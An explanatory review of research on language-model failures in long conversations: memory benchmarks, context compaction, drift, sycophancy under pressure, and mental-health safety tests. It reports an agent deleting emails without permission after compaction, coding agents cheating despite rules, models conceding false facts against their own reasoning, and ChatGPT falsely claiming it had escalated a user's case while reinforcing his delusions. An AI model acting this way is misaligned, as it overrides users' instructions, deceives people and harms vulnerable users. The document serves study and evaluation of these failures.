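Newer models also make many mistakes in long conversations when the final request depends on scattered details. *Hy-MultiTurn* contains 209 tasks in Chinese with between 12 and 76 turns. In one, the user mentions in the second message that there is cat hair all over the couch. After about forty turns of small talk about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten attractive flowers for the home, such as lilies and roses. Lilies can kill cats, so the model has to take the cat into account and leave out every flower poisonous to it.

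The designers wrote the correct answer and the grading criteria first, then added irrelevant turns and checked that none changed the answer. GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations, but met every criterion in only 41.1% of its responses. With partial credit, and the criteria weighted by importance, it scored 77.2%. Grok 4.5 was close behind, with 39.9% and 75.8%.

The table gives the partial-credit scores for the six kinds of task.

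| What the model has to do | Turns | GPT-5.5 | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail mentioned in passing | 26–60 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Follow many rules, some of them revised | 21–62 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Combine the latest values of several figures | 25–76 | 84.9 | 90.0 |
| Pick out objects that meet several conditions | 22–55 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Hold back until formal conditions are met | 12–15 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
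| Work out what a word such as "it" refers to | 18–21 | 69.0 | 78.0 |

The number of turns does not explain which tasks are hard. The shortest conversations have the lowest scores, and the longest ones, with up to 76 turns, have some of the highest. This is partly due to grading, since one central mistake, such as recommending lilies, reduces the whole score to zero in the three kinds of task with the lowest scores.

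The 41.1% figure also needs careful interpretation because a task has about 30 criteria on average. A model that met each of 30 independent criteria 97% of the time would meet all of them in only 40% of tasks. The designers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-5.5 fails in most long conversations.

Models sometimes failed even when they retained the relevant details. In one task, Grok 4.5 retained the detail about the cat and recognised lilies as poisonous, but still recommended other flowers that are dangerous to cats. Models' own earlier replies helped them retain details mentioned in passing, but also preserved outdated figures. Models combined the latest values better when they were given only the user's messages.

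### When products summarise old turns

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. When a conversation approaches this limit, many products use compaction, which replaces the older turns with a summary written by a model. The model then responds to the user's next message without the original text of those turns.

In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after this step. They showed an assistant six charts and screenshots, added unrelated conversation, and asked the same questions at four points. An answer counted only if the model gave the right value and named the right source. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions for which the model did both.

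| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |

The first three columns show the effect of irrelevant text, because the evidence and the questions stayed the same. GPT-5 was nearly unaffected. The smallest Qwen model failed almost completely at 80,000 tokens, although its context window is about three times as large, so a model can lose track of information long before its context window is full. Compaction helped the two smaller Qwen models, probably because the summary brought some of the evidence back into a much shorter text.

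At 80,000 tokens, the Qwen models scored 14 to 21 points higher when they were required to look up the stored material before answering. After compaction, the same requirement lowered their scores by 8 to 26 points. In one case the search ran but returned nothing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the stored material was less complete or differently organised after compaction. Their study used only one software system, and only six pieces of evidence in its main test, so other products may behave differently.

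A summary of fixed size must eventually lose information as the conversation grows. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of a long series of coin tosses, where the summary runs out of room for every result and the model can no longer report how a particular toss came out. But many tasks do not need a complete record. *MT-OSC*, which condenses the chat history as it grows, mostly maintained or improved scores with fewer tokens.

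Coding agents can often make up for lost text because their work remains in files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early compaction began in long programming and research tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even when GPT-5.4's history was compacted 16 or more times. But when reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

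In tasks where the agent had to rebuild an existing program, the first message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules, about 2.9 would be missing by the tenth. The losses varied widely between models. Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Cheating began before the first compaction in these runs, so the missing rules did not cause it to start.

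In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of the users' requirements. They omitted descriptions of what to build 6% of the time, but omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about 36% of the time. An agent can rediscover much of what it is building by reading its own files, but a request not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses when they inserted such instructions into long histories, with only 17% surviving on average. Their test is harsher, partly because it uses mostly smaller models and partly because each history from WildChat joins about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction at the start may seem to belong to a finished discussion. More instructions survived in shorter histories, including about 90% in one set of conversations with tool use when the histories had 10,000 tokens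 instead of 100,000.

The same researchers also tested a model that had to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not act until the user said so. It deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterwards the user wrote something like "continue", and in 30 sessions the model deleted emails without permission. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

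Keeping the user's standing instructions in a list separate from the summary preserved more than 90% of them in the larger test. But the model can still violate an instruction that has been preserved. Even when the user repeated the condition about deletions right after compaction, the model deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

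## Changes in the model's character and safety over long conversations

The model that deleted emails without permission broke a rule it had followed before the conversation was summarised, though it got no facts wrong. A model's tone, honesty, readiness to disagree or care with someone in distress can also change while the whole conversation is still in its input.

Drift is a gradual change in a model's tone, values or standards as a conversation goes on. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated beliefs or preferences rather than telling the truth. A model can be sycophantic in its first reply if the user's message contains an opinion, but a long conversation gives the user more chances to push for agreement. People also try to defeat safeguards over several turns, but drift can happen without any such attempt.

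Some changes are what the user needs. A model should simplify its answers for someone who finds them too technical, and give up an answer when the user shows that it is wrong. To help tell such adaptation from drift, researchers can put all the user's instructions and evidence into one prompt and send it to the same model in a new conversation. If the reply changes in the same way, the model was probably adapting to what the user had told it. If the change appears only after the user has repeated an objection twenty times, it would be hard to justify, because repetition adds no evidence.

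This comparison misses sycophancy that a single prompt would also produce, and it works better for facts than for tone. Someone who has just described a bereavement should get a different kind of reply from someone fixing a spreadsheet, but there is no answer key for how different it should be.

Researchers have suggested three causes of drift. Instructions at the start of the conversation may lose influence as more text follows them. The model also reads its own earlier replies and may continue in the same manner. Finally, the model may abandon a correct position if the user keeps objecting to it.

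### Instructions at the start of the conversation

Developers usually set a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's first message. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how long such instructions last by having two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French or to respond to everything with joy.

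The researchers tested the French speaker at a given round by replacing the message it had just received with a set question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then checked whether the answer was in French. A program can check whether replies follow each of the benchmark's 100 system prompts, so no person or language model has to judge them.

Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other in 200 conversations, with system prompts paired at random. As a conversation went on, each copy followed its own instruction less and less. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages. So the fading of the system prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the conversation also gave the model a pattern to imitate.

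The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights add up to 1. If a model spread them evenly, a system prompt of $s$ tokens in a text of $t$ tokens would receive the share

$$\pi(t)=\frac{s}{t}.$$

At the average message lengths in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a system prompt of 100 tokens would receive 26% of the attention after one turn and 4% after eight.

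In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, however, the measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The other speaker's messages therefore seem to matter more than the number of tokens. But the published example comes from one of the model's many attention components, and Li and colleagues note that they observed only that attention and obedience decline together. The models are also several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence for how drift might arise than for how soon it appears in current products.

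### Subjects that move a model away from its usual character

Training, as well as the system prompt, shapes a chatbot's behaviour. It gives the model the default character of a helpful assistant, which can change during a conversation even if there is no system prompt.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a hermit or a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour:

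$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. The researchers can estimate how close the model is to its usual character in a given reply by measuring how far the reply's activations lie along this direction.

They used this measure to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. A stronger model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. With all three simulated users, the three tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness.

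Lu and colleagues conclude that the chat model's position depends mostly on the most recent user message, although it appears to slide slowly when plotted turn by turn. A statistical model using only that message could account for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

If so, part of what looks like drift is the model's response to increasingly personal or philosophical messages, each of which might have a similar effect near the start of a conversation. A direct test would send a late message to the model without the earlier conversation and compare the reply with the original. If the two were similar, single-turn benchmarks could catch this part of the problem by including the kinds of message that people tend to send late.

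To test whether distance from the assistant character makes harm more likely, the researchers gave the models a role and an innocent question, then asked for something dangerous in the second turn, such as help with a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies close to the assistant character very rarely led to harmful ones. But distance is not harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant character, yet the demon produced more harmful replies.

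In one of the longer case studies, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first. Later, after the user had mentioned that relatives were worried, it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" and suggested that the family could not see what the user saw. Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages while keeping Qwen's activations within their normal range, and its replies became more measured. This is some evidence that the change in activations helps cause the bad replies. However, none of the three models is among the strongest of its time, and the researchers had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode.

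### Repeated pressure on a correct answer

A change for the worse is easier to recognise when the user disputes a fact. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) presents a benchmark of 500 five-turn dialogues in which the user pushes a view with prepared arguments. The benchmark records the turn at which the model first gives in and how many times it changes sides. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reported that single-turn tests catch the early signs of sycophancy but miss how it builds up over a conversation.

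Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the pressure to 25 turns. Each of their 100 factual conversations opens with a question that contains a false assumption. One question assumes that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight, although the sensors respond to metal. Once the tested model has corrected the mistake, Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who insists the assumption is true and raises a new objection at every turn. The simulated user reads the model's latest reply and chooses from 24 tactics, including appeals to common knowledge and to emotion, and is never allowed to concede. The pressure starts only after the model has answered, whereas the misleading talk in the BoolQ study came before the question.

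A second set of 100 conversations opens with requests for advice that rest on a stereotype about a group of people.

Claude Sonnet 5 also judges the replies. It records a collapse, which ends the conversation, only when the model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had failed by each point. The first column counts first replies that did not give the correct position, and the later columns include these failures.

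| Model | False facts: first reply | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 62 |

A single-turn test would have recorded only the first replies, which were right 92% to 98% of the time. On the stereotypes, none of the four models failed in its first reply, so a single-turn test would have given all four the same score. After 25 turns, two of them had collapsed in about a fifth of these conversations and the other two in more than half.

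The strict definition of collapse leaves out some bad replies. In one conversation, a model advised a traveller to treat everyone in a country as a possible thief, but did not state that they were thieves. The judge gave this a low score without counting it as a collapse. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

#### Wearing down, or more chances to fail

The percentages in the table are cumulative, so they would rise with the number of turns even if a model's resistance stayed the same throughout. The chance of collapse per turn is more informative. If $S_a$ conversations remain after turn $a$ and $S_b$ after turn $b$, the average chance per turn in between is

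$$h=1-\left(\frac{S_b}{S_a}\right)^{1/(b-a)}.$$

The four models had 400 conversations about false facts in total. The model had not yet collapsed in 381 of them after the first reply, 232 after turn 5, 124 after turn 10, 96 after turn 15 and 72 after turn 25. The chance of collapse per turn was therefore about 12% from turn 2 to turn 10, about 5% from turn 11 to turn 15, and about 3% after that.

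The fall in the chance of giving in suggests that pressure did not steadily weaken the models' resistance. The fall may hide some weakening, because the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first and leave the ones where it is firm. But Tang and colleagues also found that signs of a weakening position did not reliably predict a later collapse. Models sometimes conceded a point and then returned to the correct answer. The simplest reading is that a persistent user gets many attempts, and the model fails the whole conversation if one of them succeeds.

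The rates also depend heavily on the simulated user. DeepSeek had collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of conversations when the researchers used the prepared arguments from the older five-turn benchmark, and in 50% when the simulated user responded to what DeepSeek wrote. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated user lowered the rate at turn 25 from 92% to 75%. Changing how randomly DeepSeek chose its words made almost no difference.

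The results for turn 5 are probably more relevant to ordinary use than those for turn 25. Few WildChat conversations go beyond ten turns, and people would rarely continue one disagreement for that long.

The model's position weakened in 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 26% of those that relied on credibility, 22% of those with a plain objection and 20% of those with a faulty logical argument. This doesn't establish that emotion is the most effective tactic, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

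#### The correct answer in the model's reasoning

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek kept to the correct explanation until turn 12, then agreed that the sensors measure weight. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not include one.

Tang and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning contained the correct fact at the moment of collapse. On the false facts, it did in 83% of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In many of these conversations, the model still had the right information, so more knowledge would not have prevented the failure. Training a model to reason at length did not prevent it either. Among small Olmo models, the reasoning version collapsed about as often as the ordinary version on false facts (88%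 versus 90%) and more often on stereotypes (62% versus 44%).

*SPINE* lacks a useful control, a version that puts the question and all the user's objections in a single prompt. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) has this control for a single round of pressure on models that handle images as well as text. The model receives the pressure either with the question or in a second turn, after it has answered. Comparing the two can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of having given an answer earlier.

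### Users in distress and the model's own replies

Agreement can do more damage when the user is ill. A person who has hardly slept and feels invincible may enjoy an enthusiastic reply that a healthy person could safely ignore. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested nine chatbots for this kind of harm in 810 conversations (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

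Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all the users, with instructions to provoke unsafe replies while staying in character. The researchers paired each of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan or growing dependent on the chatbot. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

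In discussing how to test chatbots' safety in mental health, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that a fixed set of prompts loses its value as a test once developers have trained models on it. This is one reason to generate new conversations for each test.

A language model rated every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The ratings rose over the course of the conversations, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the replies became worse and then recovered. The ratings were significantly lower with simulated users who had the same six aims but no mental-health condition.

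The rise does not isolate the effect of conversation length. The simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail, so later messages could also be harder to answer well. Because a conversation could stop as soon as the chatbot failed, many may have ended on their worst reply, which by itself would make risk seem to grow.

Average ratings varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because a Claude model had played the user and Claude models had also given ratings, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's in the main test. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family.

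As in DistressBench, clinicians found it hard to agree on single replies. The ratings of 27 clinicians correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the language model's ratings. The automatic ratings were thus about as good as a second clinician's, which is a modest standard.

#### Replacing one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested what causes bad replies by changing single messages. They found the first reply rated at least 7 in a conversation and went back to the user message just before it. They kept this message in one branch and replaced it with a calmer version in the other, and the chatbot replied again in both. In a second experiment, they kept the user's message, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue.

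Both changes made the next reply by the chatbot safer. The size of the two effects can be compared by dividing the test statistic $T$ by the square root of the number of pairs, here 482:

$$d=\frac{|T|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This gives an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations for the calmer user message ($T=-38.29$) and about 0.4 for the safer chatbot reply ($T=-9.33$).

Replacing the chatbot's reply lowered the ratings over the following five turns by a small amount, 0.41 points on average, with no clear sign that the benefit faded. This supports the idea that a model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies. However, some of the effect may have come through the simulated user, who could respond differently to a safer reply.

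Lu and colleagues found that a reply depends mostly on the message just before it, which is consistent with the larger effect of the user's message. So are the results for ordinary tasks, where replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" helped only a little on average. A model's own past replies influence it, but on this evidence they are a weaker cause of bad conduct than the user's latest message.

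### Evidence from real conversations

Tests with simulated users can show that a model fails under certain conditions, but not that real users meet those conditions. OpenAI gave some evidence that they do in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

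OpenAI's admission deserves some weight because it goes against the company's interest and is based on data that outsiders don't have. But OpenAI did not say how often such failures happen, how long the conversations were or how much worse the replies became.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks had a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). He had no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks he came to believe that the technology the world depends on was in danger and that its fate rested on him. He gave up this belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

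Steven Adler, who had earlier led safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. ChatGPT also urged him to report the weaknesses to the US National Security Agency. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages.

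ChatGPT kept making false claims after Brooks had realised what was happening. When he asked it to report to OpenAI, it replied that it had passed the conversation on for internal review. Hours later it told him that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start such a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first answered with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

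#### What a single case can show

The transcript shows that a widely used product could fail this way repeatedly over weeks, with a user who had no known illness. Its details of the failure also help test designers write realistic scenarios. For example, few single-turn benchmarks would include a false promise to escalate a complaint.

Brooks's case became known because it went badly, so it cannot show how common such conversations are. Estimating their frequency also requires a count of similar conversations that went well, and nobody publishes transcripts of ChatGPT calmly talking a user out of a grand theory.

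The case also doesn't establish whether the conversation's length contributed to the delusion. A long conversation may have weakened ChatGPT's safeguards, but a person who believes he must save the world will also write a great deal, so the length could be a result of the delusion as well as a cause. Gemini's role in the case suggests that length may have mattered, since Gemini presumably had not taken part in the weeks of earlier messages. But it was a different model, and Brooks may already have begun to doubt his belief.

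In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A Santa Clara University page on chatbot psychosis gives the number of weekly users as 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

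These figures cover people who may be in difficulty, whether or not a chatbot harmed them. Many would have had the same symptoms without using one, and the figures do not separate short conversations from long ones.

Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the true share, an automatic detector that finds every such message but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

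Another reason for caution, according to Adler (quoted by Santa Clara University), is that AI companies choose what to publish about their products' effects on mental health and are more inclined to publish what makes them look good.

### How developers and others test long conversations

A system card is a developer's report of the tests it has run on a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an October 2025 update to ChatGPT meant to improve its replies to people in distress. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI says it is adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

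In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses complied with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also built a separate set of long conversations from real-world scenarios in which failure was especially likely, and it reports reliability of over 95% on that set.

The two sets contain different scenarios, so 91% and 95% do not show that the model is safer in long conversations. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, as the company notes.

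A later announcement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports progress on long conversations in relative terms. Safe responses "improved by 50%" in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting values, because a relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

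As well as drift, the 2026 tests measure whether a model uses earlier messages to interpret later ones. In their scenarios, a request that would be harmless by itself becomes dangerous because the user has already hinted at a plan. A model that ignored the history would fail, whereas ignoring the user's earlier objections might help it in a drift test such as *SPINE*. A developer therefore can't make long conversations safe simply by reducing the influence of earlier messages, because the model needs some of them to recognise the danger.

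Signs of danger may even appear in an earlier conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats with the same person. With these notes, safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The announcement again gives no starting values.

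The Christchurch Call Foundation built the Elevate benchmark to test how chatbots respond to people who may be moving towards violent extremism. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about the test of 11 chatbots.

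Rice explains that most earlier work on AI and terrorism dealt with practical help, such as planning an attack. Elevate deals with an earlier stage, when a person's motivation is still forming. In some of its scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to decline or answer only in part. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid pushing them further towards an ideology. Sycophancy was one of the team's first concerns about the grievance scenarios.

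A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges think it has failed. The team did not require a unanimous verdict because people differ over where venting ends and radicalisation begins. This is a harder version of the problem of telling drift from adaptation, since a sympathetic reply to an angry person can be good support or the first step towards endorsing the anger.

The division Rice describes is based on what the user wants, not the number of turns, so if chatbots did worse on grievances than on requests for information, that would not show that longer conversations are more dangerous.

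## Real people and simulated users

In most of the tests described so far, a script or another language model took the user's place. A real user decides what to tell the chatbot, what to leave out and whether to believe the answer. A model can therefore do well in a simulated conversation and still be of little help to people. To find out how much simulated tests miss, researchers can compare three scores on the same task:

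- **The model alone** receives the whole task in one prompt, and its reply is graded.
- **The model with a simulated user** gets the task through a conversation with another language model.
- **The person with the model** talks to the chatbot and then gives an answer of their own, which is the one that counts.

The difference between the first and the last of these scores has two parts:

$$P_{\text{alone}}-P_{\text{person}}=\underbrace{(P_{\text{alone}}-P_{\text{simulated}})}_{\text{loss that simulation detects}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{simulated}}-P_{\text{person}})}_{\text{loss that simulation misses}}.$$

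If the second part is negative, simulation exaggerates the loss. Having several turns does not cause all of the loss, since a person can leave out a symptom or ignore good advice in a single exchange.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

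Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. For the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models.

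| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

For identifying conditions, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points with simulated patients and was at least another 26 points lower with real people. For choosing a course of action, accuracy did not fall with simulated patients, but it was at least 13 points lower with real people than with simulated ones.

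The chatbots did not help people do better than they would have done anyway. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

Simulated patients also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people chose the best course of action only 2 to 3 points more often. Their scores for naming conditions showed no relationship to people's scores. Scores on medical licensing exam questions were no better at predicting difficulty. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. With only ten scenarios, these relationships are uncertain,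 but a strong one would probably have been visible.

#### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, on average about 26 percentage points less often than when the models received the whole scenario. The rate for participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower, so more than half of the total drop occurred after the models had replied.

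One reason is that the models also suggested wrong conditions. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate the difference between models and participants, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count as correct. Longer lists are more likely to include one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

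The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two users described symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o told the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent replies, though a doctor would probably have asked the first user whether the headache came on suddenly.

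The participants were not ill, and the three models date from 2024. A newer model might reduce the first loss with better questions. To reduce the second, it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

### Benchmark questions with a person in between

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, on maths, physics and moral judgement, into conversations between people and chatbots. The main study recruited 650 people in the US, who each answered three questions alone and nine with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half of them had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, and the others could use it immediately. Everyone received a small bonus for each correct answer. Participants could not copy and paste the question, so they had to retype it or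 put it in their own words.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the results for people who could use the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
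| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

On maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone, or better. GPT-4o scored an average of about 25 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but 9 points higher when people used them. A company deciding between a cheap and an expensive model could reasonably choose differently depending on which gap it considered.

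When the models were tested without users and could explain their answers freely, their scores differed from those of people using the models by 10 points on average. The average difference rose to 21 points when the models had to answer with a single letter, as on many leaderboards. About half of the apparent difference between benchmark and use therefore came from the answer format.

Unlike the medical chatbots, GPT-4o clearly helped people with maths and physics. One likely reason is that the comparison group in *ChatBench* answered alone, without a search engine. Among participants who tried each question first, using a chatbot changed 54% of wrong answers to right ones and only 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

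#### Errors that people add and errors they correct

In only 34% of the conversations, the person repeated the question almost exactly, received an answer and submitted it. Laban and colleagues cite this figure as the share of people who revealed the whole question, but that share may have been higher, because the 34% counts only conversations that met all three conditions.

To see how people add errors, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the person did not use it. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In most cases, the person's first message did not closely copy the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out a number needed for the calculation.

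So in *ChatBench* the loss came mainly before the model's answer, and in the medical experiment more of it came afterwards. This makes sense because the MMLU participants could pick whichever of the four options the chatbot named, whereas the patients had to choose among several plausible illnesses.

People using the model also correctly answered some questions that it almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person's wording or follow-up seems to have helped. In the rest, people answered correctly even though the model had not given them the answer. This happened especially often with Llama.

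#### Predicting the human result

For each question, the researchers compared the accuracy of people using a model with that of a simulated user using the same model. The table shows the correlations on questions held back for testing.

| Prediction from | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| An ordinary simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulator, trained on conversations from the study | 0.63 | 0.65 |

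The ordinary simulated user predicted the human results less well than a single-turn test did. It rarely made the mistakes people make, and its results greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training the simulator improved its predictions, but for Llama they were only slightly better than those from the single-turn test.

### How simulated users write and behave

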